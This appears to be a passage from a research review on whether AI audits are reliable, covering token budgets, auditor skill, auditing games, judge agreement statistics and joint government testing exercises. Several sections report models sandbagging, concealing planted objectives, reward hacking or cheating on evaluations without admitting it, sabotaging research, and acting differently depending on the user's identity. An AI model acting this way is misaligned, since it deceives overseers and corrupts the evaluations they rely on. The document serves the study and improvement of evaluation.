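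Other studies support the general trend, but not precise forecasts for individual tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on mathematical programming puzzles a model already solves fairly reliably, the tokens spent per correct answer usually grew more slowly than human solving time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 software tasks with experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. These software tasks span a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's, which makes a trend harder to see.

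Success rates climb smoothly with the token budget, partly because each task has something like a threshold, and a larger budget passes more of these thresholds. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies relatively little between successful runs. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten runs of 5 million will probably all fail where one run of 50 million would succeed. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in a risk assessment.

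### Cost per run and cost per success

Large budgets are cheaper than they sound. With the 50 million token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The expense comes from doing many runs. At $10 a run, five runs on each task in a 71-task suite, the size of one of AISI's, would cost $3,550 per model.

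The newest models can do far harder work for similar money. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved a range with stronger defences in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026).

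Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A note on capability metrics by METR (2026) gives an equivalent formula:

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs costing $0.40 each and in 30% of runs costing $10 each. The expected cost per success is $8 with the small budget and about $33 with the large one. Anyone who can afford 20 of the $0.40 runs can expect one success, so a 5% success rate is less reassuring than it looks. But if all the successes in those runs came from a few easy tasks, more runs at the same budget would not solve the rest, so an auditor should calculate the cost per success separately for each task.

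AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, then rises as failed runs go on longer. They suggest finding the budget where this cost is lowest to avoid wasting money. That budget may not show the most a model can do, though, and an attacker who badly wants a single success may spend much more. Cost per success also has no finite value when every attempt fails, and it goes out of date as token prices fall.

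It does have the clear advantage of recording the resources models actually use. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of analog chip layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. Using more does not guarantee a better result, even on the same tasks. Gemini with the planner-executor scaffold was both the most accurate and the cheapest combination at Level 2 in Starace's comparison of scaffolds.

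### The auditor's own time

The testing budget also includes people's working hours. In METR's first study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), engineers spent two to three weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improving the scaffold over repeated trials. The other models got the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. Kwa and colleagues say that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and call their results a reasonable lower bound.

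Starace points out that they did not measure that difference in a controlled comparison, so an unknown part of o1's lead over other models may come from the engineers' work. Existing curves show how much another 10 million tokens changes the result, but there is no comparable curve for another week of an engineer's time.

The labor probably costs more than the computing. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for a software engineer, two to three 40-hour weeks cost about $11,500 to $17,200, roughly three to five times the $3,550 of computing in the example above. Outside assessors who get only days with a model cannot do this work, whatever their budget.

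METR's current routine, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is more uniform. Staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but with repairs, restarts and checks for reward hacking, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

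Evaluators check whether the model had enough tokens. In a comparison of scaffolds, METR (2026) capped Claude Opus 4.5 at 8 million tokens and GPT-5 at 16 million, then recalculated the scores as if the runs had stopped earlier. A sudden jump in score just before the cap would suggest that the model was rushing to submit unfinished work.

### Two auditors and one threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of 100 cyber tasks. Auditors D and E test the same model with the same tasks and scaffold, and give it one attempt at each task. D caps each attempt at 2 million tokens and E at 50 million. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that the model solves a task whenever the cap allows enough tokens.

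| Tokens the model needs | Tasks | Solved in D's test | Solved in E's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 million | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 10 million | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 to 50 million | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| More than 50 million, or unsolvable for this model | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | | **12%** | **29%** |

D reports that the model is below the threshold, and E reports that it is above. Even a cap of 10 million tokens would have given a success rate of 21%. The developer's promise is ambiguous because it specifies a success rate but not a budget. If E's attempts cost $10 each, the whole test costs $1,000, so D's smaller cap saved less than $1,000 and left the model without the extra safeguards.

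## How much does it matter who does the audit?

Auditors D and E reached opposite results because they chose different token caps. They could have differed even with the same cap, because an audit also depends on the auditor's skill at probing and reading. Probing is deciding what to ask a model and what situations to put it in. Reading is working out what the model did from the record of a run. An auditor can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an auditor might set a task that tempts a model to cheat, then score the cheating as a success.

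Both skills are hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers get around this with planted-behaviour tests, in which they train a behaviour or a hidden ability into a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. The same tests could be used as an exam for auditors.

### Teams of people

In an early test of this kind, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of four teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how often a competent team would fail.

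The test also left out harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One group of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid some of their ability during tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging.

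The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got three of the five wrong. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

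Access explains part of this failure. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which prompting had not reliably done. An auditor limited to prompting could therefore miss the hidden ability, however skilled they are. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so the auditors had to judge whether a higher score meant that a model had been sandbagging.

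The comparison involved only one team, and it does not isolate the effect of access because the auditors had already spent 160 hours on the same models by the second phase. Taylor and colleagues later tried several other methods, knowing the answers, and found no strong evidence that any of them would have won the game, so the team's choice of methods was probably not its main problem.

Results also depend heavily on how well the planted behaviour is hidden. In a practice round with simpler models, the same kind of team did much better in 40 person-hours, although it missed one sandbagging model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to hide it. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless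 models. This result is weak evidence of how well the same person would do against a model that hides what it is doing.

### Same access, different skill

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 target models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and trained the targets not to confess. The auditor could write up to 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses. It investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools.

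With ordinary chat, the auditor model found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. An extra tool let it give the target plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things the target hides in conversation. The tool made almost no difference, partly because the auditor never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a version in which another model wrote a varied set of texts, ran them all and returned the results, and the success rate rose to 58%.

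Both versions gave the same kind of access to the target, so the gain of more than 20 percentage points came from using that access more often and with better inputs. This comparison is clearer evidence for the effect of skill than any of the tests with human teams.

More information could also make the auditor worse. When it received summaries of conversations that another automated tool had held with the target, its success rate fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped it notice targets that defer to mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Auditor models that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often and used many of those probes on ideas from the summaries. Human auditors who start from a developer's own test results may face a similar risk, though this experiment did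 not test people.

How the target was trained affected the auditor's success rate more than most tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above the default. Two auditors with different tools may therefore agree on such a target because neither finds anything.

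These rates are for a small auditor model with a small budget, and would probably be higher for a stronger model. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it was tested on different targets, so we can't tell from the two results which agent is better.

### Two auditor models, the same targets

Planted-behaviour tests measure whether an auditor finds a known problem, not whether two auditors give an ordinary model similar scores. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied the second question using Petri, a widely used tool for automated audits. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript.

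They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 as targets, which makes four pairs. All the scenarios involved coding agents, and the auditors looked for three behaviours:

- harmful compliance, where the target follows harmful instructions mixed in with harmless tasks
- reward hacking, where it uses an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task
- sycophancy, where it supports a bad code change because the user insists

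Each auditor worked with no extra material, with a real codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark. Slater and colleagues planned 20 runs for every combination. Three judge models scored each run from 1 to 10, and the study used their average. These are the mean scores for reward hacking:

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
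|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.1 to 2.6 and 3.7 to 5.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the GPT-5.6 audit would conclude that Grok rarely does this.

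Which auditor found more sycophancy depended on the model being audited. Grok's audits of DeepSeek produced a higher average sycophancy score than GPT-5.6's (7.4 against 5.7), but its audits of Grok produced a lower one (2.4 against 3.4). These gaps are small enough that chance may account for some of them. Without extra material, both auditors found DeepSeek more sycophantic than Grok. With the codebase, GPT-5.6 found Grok slightly more sycophantic than DeepSeek (5.0 against 4.1), while the Grok auditor still found DeepSeek much more sycophantic than Grok (6.5 against 2.8).

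The choice of material had an even larger effect. Benchmark transcripts raised the reward-hacking score in every pair, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The transcripts came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and most of the increase remained when the auditors received only this abstract. A short explanation of what reward hacking looks like and how it might arise was apparently enough to produce most of the effect, whereas Slater and colleagues had expected auditors to learn the target's weaknesses from its past behaviour.

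The increase also disappeared when Slater and colleagues switched to another group's instructions, which describe reward hacking differently. Auditors therefore cannot rely on past transcripts to improve the next audit.

The codebase lowered the scores that were high enough to fall, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. A similar drop appeared in three of the four pairs under the other group's instructions. The codebase may have limited the auditor to a scenario that was poor at provoking the behaviour, in which case the lower score understates the problem. Or the target may behave better when a scenario looks like real work, in which case the lower score is more accurate. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so it does not show which auditor was right.

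Slater and colleagues point to harmful compliance by DeepSeek as a particularly stark disagreement between the two auditors. It is weaker evidence than the reward-hacking scores because the auditors can be compared in only one of the three conditions. OpenAI's service refused GPT-5.6's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk except when GPT-5.6 had the codebase. For the same reason, they left GPT-5.6 out of their statistical analysis of this behaviour. An auditor model's safeguards can therefore prevent it from doing an audit.

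### Does the model recognise its auditor?

A model's behaviour may also depend on who is asking, and some software includes that information in the model's input. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, includes the email address of the user's account. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this feature to present Claude with 280 different users: well-known people in AI, their invented colleagues, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

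The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said, and graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, than with ordinary users. Invented employees of those people's organisations had a weaker effect in the same direction.

A few individuals, most of them safety researchers, made a larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the same confidence measure fell by 5 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. In a smaller comparison across 24 models from several developers, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for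 16.

An auditor would rarely notice this by reading the model's reasoning, since Claude mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials in the main experiment. Auditors can use a neutral account, but models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

The finding matters most for audits of how a model behaves. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude how likely it was to solve hard problems, and it gave slightly lower estimates to well-known people in AI. They did not check whether it solved fewer problems for them, so their results do not show that a capability score depends on the tester's name. The average shifts are also tiny compared with the differences between auditors in the Petri study.

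### Reading the same runs differently

After the testing, reviewers still have to interpret the results. METR's reviewers cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 at this stage. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores. If a model succeeds by cheating and nobody flags the run, that success still counts toward the estimate.

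Finding the cheating does not settle how to count it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Depending on how METR treated those runs, it got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, here at a 50% chance of success:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
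|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is cautious about crediting the model, but could understate its ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those runs out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Two auditors with the same runs could still have published estimates more than 20 times apart without either making an arithmetic error.

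The UK's AISI also found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It also uses a language model to search for cheating at scale, but says this monitor may miss cases. Auditors can't rely on asking the tested models instead, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI can say only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, because the evidence depends on readers noticing the cheating.

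### How well people read

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human readers. One researcher carried out 10 small research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits of these projects. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full research record, AI assistants, and unlimited computing power to run their own experiments.

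The auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments as more likely sabotaged than not, but also 17 of 49 honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues summarise this as an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was not significantly better than guessing. The auditors' probabilities would have been slightly more accurate, on average, if they had answered 50% every time.

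Recognising the specific problem was harder still. Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other major flaws. In another, one of four auditors found the only major flaw, so whether anyone noticed a flaw could depend on which auditor the project got.

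Combining the best findings from two audits raised the average score from 21.9% for a single audit to 33.9%, and combining those from all of a project's audits raised it to 47%. These scores include half credit for partial diagnoses. If every flaw were equally hard and auditors missed flaws independently, two audits would score about 39% (1 − 0.781²). The actual figure is lower, which suggests that some flaws are hard for everybody. The combined scores depend on somebody being able to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, which Shenoy and colleagues did not test.

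Splitting the same working time among several auditors appeared to work better than giving it all to one. On major flaws, the combined findings of three auditors after 30 minutes each scored 39%, while a single auditor scored 25.2% after 90 minutes. The 39% is calculated from reports that auditors filed 30 minutes into 90-minute audits. They knew how long they had and might have worked differently with less time.

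More experienced auditors did not clearly do better, but only 15 people with usable scores answered the questions about their background, and some experience levels included only one or two people. Auditors did not clearly improve with practice either, even though they learned the right answer after each audit. There is too little data to conclude that skill does not matter, and Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of safety research might do significantly better.

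Some AI readers scored higher than the humans. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 37.1% on the same measure of diagnosis and GPT-6 Astra averaged 32.6%, although neither could run experiments. Neither model's lead over the humans was statistically significant. Weaker models scored close to the humans or below them. Humans and models found different flaws, so replacing one with the other would lose some findings.

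### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-auditor reliability is the degree to which different auditors reach the same findings about the same system. The obvious measure is the share of findings they agree on, but this can be high even when they disagree on almost all the important ones.

Suppose two auditors each examine the same 50 claims about a model and either pass or fail each claim:

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
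|---|---|---|---|
| **First auditor passes** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **First auditor fails** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

They agree on 42 claims, or 84%. But each passes 88% of the claims, so they would agree often even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Both would pass a claim 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would fail it 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12), for a total of 78.9% agreement by chance.

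Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the auditors actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.840 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects disagreement about which claims failed, and those are the claims a regulator would care about most. Each auditor failed six claims, but they had only two in common.

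Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both auditors had passed 21 claims, both had failed 21, and they had disagreed on the other eight as before, they would still agree on 84% of claims. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean that the auditors are unreliable or that the sample had too few failures to test them properly, and readers need the full table to tell which.

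Kappa in this form compares two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and can give more weight to larger disagreements, so that on a ten-point scale a 2 against a 9 counts for more than an 8 against a 9. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the 50 claims above, alpha is 0.25, almost the same as kappa.

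In the Petri study, the three judge models had an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 on the three behaviours, which Slater and colleagues call moderate. Alpha was at most 0.15 for how realistic the scenarios were. Most of the realism scores fell within a narrow range, so the judges could give similar scores and still have a low alpha. Kappa was low for the same reason for the two auditors who passed nearly everything.

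The judges' alpha measures only how closely models agree when they score transcripts that an auditor model has already produced. Slater and colleagues collected no human scores. Grok 4.5 received 1.7 in one auditor's audits and 4.8 in the other's. The same three judges scored both, so the gap came from the probing, and even perfect agreement between the judges would not have removed it.

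## What happened when two or more institutes tested the same model?

Slater and colleagues compared two auditor models. Since 2024, government institutes have made similar comparisons by testing the same model, each with its own staff and software. These joint exercises are the most direct evidence so far on whether different auditors get the same results, although there are few of them and the institutes ran them mainly to improve their methods. When two institutes tested one model on the same set of tasks, their scores differed by anywhere from almost nothing to 23 percentage points.

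### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies, used this pilot to prepare for its first meeting. All three ran two public benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about texts, some of which the texts do not answer. The Network knew that both were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the pilot was about the testing process.

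On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how long the model's reasoning could be. After the teams fixed these problems, the model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test.

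Singapore at first counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong, but only 3.8% after debugging, so more than three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes were faults in the test. Debugging could close this gap because the teams agreed on what the software should do, and one team's software was not doing it. If the Network's published margins are standard errors, the remaining 1.6-point difference between the UK and the US is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance or a small difference in method.

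The SQuAD 2.0 F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed instead because the teams wrote different prompts. They did this deliberately to see how much the prompt mattered, and the US team spent extra time tuning its prompt to the benchmark.

| Institute | Examples shown | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
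| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

None of these scores contains an error, so debugging would not bring them together. The UK's test has an elicitation gap of at least 9.4 points, and the US score is also only a lower bound. Whether the UK or the US figure is more useful depends on the claim. Someone who types a plain question will probably get results closer to the UK's, while a claim about the most the model can do needs the US approach. The gap is larger than the one Epoch AI found when it varied the prompts for a newer model, which fits Epoch's observation that prompts mattered more for older models.

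The Network proposed that institutes register their methods before testing. It also discussed reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which would have shown readers a range of 73 to 83 instead of a single number.

### The exercises of 2025

A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third was larger and tested agents, with one strand on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

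Neither strand gives separate scores from two institutes for the same model in the same test. In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings. The report pools their results. The exercise is therefore better evidence about why auditors might disagree than about how often they do.

The cybersecurity teams gave two open models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each task. On InterCode, a set of 79 capture-the-flag challenges, Model E solved 67.5% and Model F 56.5% with the ordinary prompt. The scores were 62.0% and 55.6% when the prompt added an instruction to reason through the problem, and 62.8% and 50.8% with a version that included a worked example. A statistical model of all the runs showed no significant effect from the prompt. In the pilot, by contrast, the team that worked hardest on its prompt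 got the highest score.

Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that neither model could download, and both failed it every time.

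Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks were still solvable in other ways, but think the faults may have lowered the scores. If every flagged failure had been a success, Model E would have solved about 72% and Model F about 74%, reversing their order. The true effect is probably much smaller, since many of those attempts would have failed anyway. But institutes that share a faulty set of tasks can all get the same wrong result, so agreement between them would not reveal the fault.

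The report also contradicts itself. Its detailed analysis finds that raising the temperature lowered Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. The data support the detailed analysis, since Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, repeats the error, so someone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

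In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests, and staff from several countries labelled transcripts in nine languages as pass or fail. Two judge models labelled the same transcripts. According to UK AISI, one judge model disagreed with the human label in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second. These rates are not corrected for chance.

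Human annotators and judge models sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, the annotators considered the request malicious, but the judge models classed it as harmless. They also disagreed about the agent's behaviour. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished the task.

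Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some marked cases "not applicable" where others forced a pass or fail. This affects the rates because the main figures exclude cases that people marked not applicable. In the report's Mandarin section, the second judge disagreed with people on 45% of fraud cases and 65% of leaks, which is inconsistent with an overall maximum of 41%. The section attributes the disagreement partly to cases marked not applicable, so the two calculations may have treated those cases differently.

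### One set of scenarios, two pipelines

In June 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes published the closest comparison so far. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six from each institute. In each scenario, the agent comes across sensitive information while doing ordinary work, without anyone attacking it.

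In one scenario, an assistant has to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes mention that the assistant's employer may sue the other company. A run is fully correct if the assistant completes every part of the job, including reminding its colleagues about the possible lawsuit. A run is fully safe if nothing confidential reaches the other company.

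Both institutes tested the same three models, labelled A, B and C, ten times on each scenario, for 720 runs in total. They used the same written criteria and the same fourth model, which judged the runs and played the user. They gave the agents similar ReAct scaffolds but built the rest of their testing software separately to see whether that would change the findings. Korea based its pipeline on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AISI.

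| Component | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Software | In-house pipeline | Pipeline based on Inspect |
| Agent's tools | Simulated or locally run services | Live or locally run services |
| Simulated user | Takes turns with the agent | Replies when the agent uses a special tool to ask |
| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |

The next table gives the share of runs on Singapore's six scenarios that were both fully correct and fully safe. Its last column subtracts the average gap between the institutes from each model's own gap:

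model-specific gap = gap for that model − average gap across models

| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap (points) | Average gap (points) | Model-specific gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 | 7.2 | −5.6 |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | −3.3 | 7.2 | −10.6 |

The gap between Singapore's and Korea's scores varies too much across the three models for Korea's pipeline to be simply harder. If it were, every model would lose about the same amount there and the last column would be close to zero. The average gap is about 7 points, but no model has a gap near that size. The average is positive only because of Model B, and without it Korea's scores are slightly higher than Singapore's. Adding 7 points to every Korean score would therefore make the comparison worse for A and C and still leave B 16 points short.

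Model B handled sensitive information almost perfectly in both countries, with 60 of 60 runs fully safe in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea. It did less well on correctness, meeting 292 of 320 criteria in Singapore and 274 in Korea, a difference of less than 6 percentage points. But a run counts as fully correct only if it meets every correctness criterion, and most of Model B's imperfect runs missed just one. The 18 extra misses in Korea therefore resulted in 14 fewer fully correct runs, a gap of 23 percentage points.

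Chance is another possible explanation. If the 60 runs on each side were independent, equivalent pipelines would produce a gap as large as 35 successes against 21 in about one of every 100 comparisons. That calculation overstates the evidence against chance, because each set of 60 runs consists of six scenarios repeated ten times. The repeats show how reliably a model handles those six scenarios but reveal little about how it would handle other scenarios.

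Model B also passed every run of one scenario in both countries, so at most five scenarios can have contributed to the gap. Even if Singapore's score was higher in all five, five differences would all fall in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The evidence that the pipelines affected Model B on these scenarios is fairly good, but the evidence that they would do so on new ones is weak.

### What might have caused the gap

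The pipelines differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The way they used the simulated user may have mattered. In Korea, the agent had to decide to ask for information, and a model that seldom asks could miss a detail it needs. In Singapore, the user and the agent took turns automatically. In about 5% of the Singapore runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user behaved like an assistant, but Baek and colleagues saw no clear effect on the scores.

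The judge model probably explains only part of the gap. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. Agreement was lowest for Model B in Korea, at 125 of 136, but most of those disagreements were on the Korean scenarios. On Singapore's scenarios, where the large gap arose, the reviewers disagreed with the judge about Model B on 2 of 61 criteria. Agreement was much higher than in the 2025 exercise, which Baek and colleagues attribute to giving the judge narrow, factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password.

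Even when the questions are narrow, a judge and a human reviewer can disagree about how to score an agent that never reaches the risky step. In one run, the agent read only the titles of some software issues and never opened the text that contained the secrets. The judge called this safe. The human reviewer wanted to mark the run "not applicable", because the agent had not shown that it could keep a secret.

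These untested criteria affect Model A's safety score. On Singapore's scenarios, the model met 242 of the 284 safety criteria that Singapore could test (85.2%) and 222 of the 253 that Korea could test (87.7%), so it looks slightly safer in Korea's test. (The paper prints 80.0% for Singapore, which does not match its counts.) But Korea left 37 criteria untested and Singapore only 6. If untested criteria count as failures, the scores are 83.4% for Singapore and 76.6% for Korea, and the model looks less safe in Korea's test. Neither method is clearly right, so a report needs to include the number of untested criteria.

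### Which conclusions survived

On Singapore's scenarios, the two institutes ranked the models as follows:

| Measure | Ranking in Singapore's runs | Ranking in Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct runs | B 58.3%, C 50.0%, A 38.3% | C 43.3%, A 41.7%, B 35.0% |
| Correctness criteria met | B 91.3%, A and C 80.0% | B 85.6%, A 82.5%, C 82.2% |
| Fully safe runs | B 100%, C 55.0%, A 51.7% | B 98.3%, A 56.7%, C 47.5% |
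| Fully correct and safe runs | B 58.3%, C 23.3%, A 16.7% | B 35.0%, C 26.7%, A 15.0% |

Model B was the safest overall in both countries, and also on the Korean scenarios. Its lead was large enough to hold despite the differences between the pipelines. In a scenario where a pushy customer demands a supplier's name and prices, Model B met every safety criterion in both pipelines, while Models A and C met 43% to 58%. Both institutes also found that an agent can do its job almost perfectly and still leak information. They agreed that no model passed everything, but they would have agreed on this even if their scores had been much further apart.

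The models' ranking on correctness differed between the two institutes. Model B had the most fully correct runs in Singapore and the fewest in Korea, although it met the largest share of criteria in both. A company that wanted the most accurate agent could therefore have picked a different model depending on which institute's results and which measure it used.

The institutes agreed much more closely on the six Korean scenarios. In Singapore's tests, models A, B and C were fully correct and safe in 21.4%, 36.4% and 19.2% of runs. In Korea's tests, the figures were 20.0%, 31.7% and 18.3%. Singapore left out 17 runs that had reached its step limit. If those count as failures, its figures become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and the two institutes' results differ by no more than 2 percentage points for any model.

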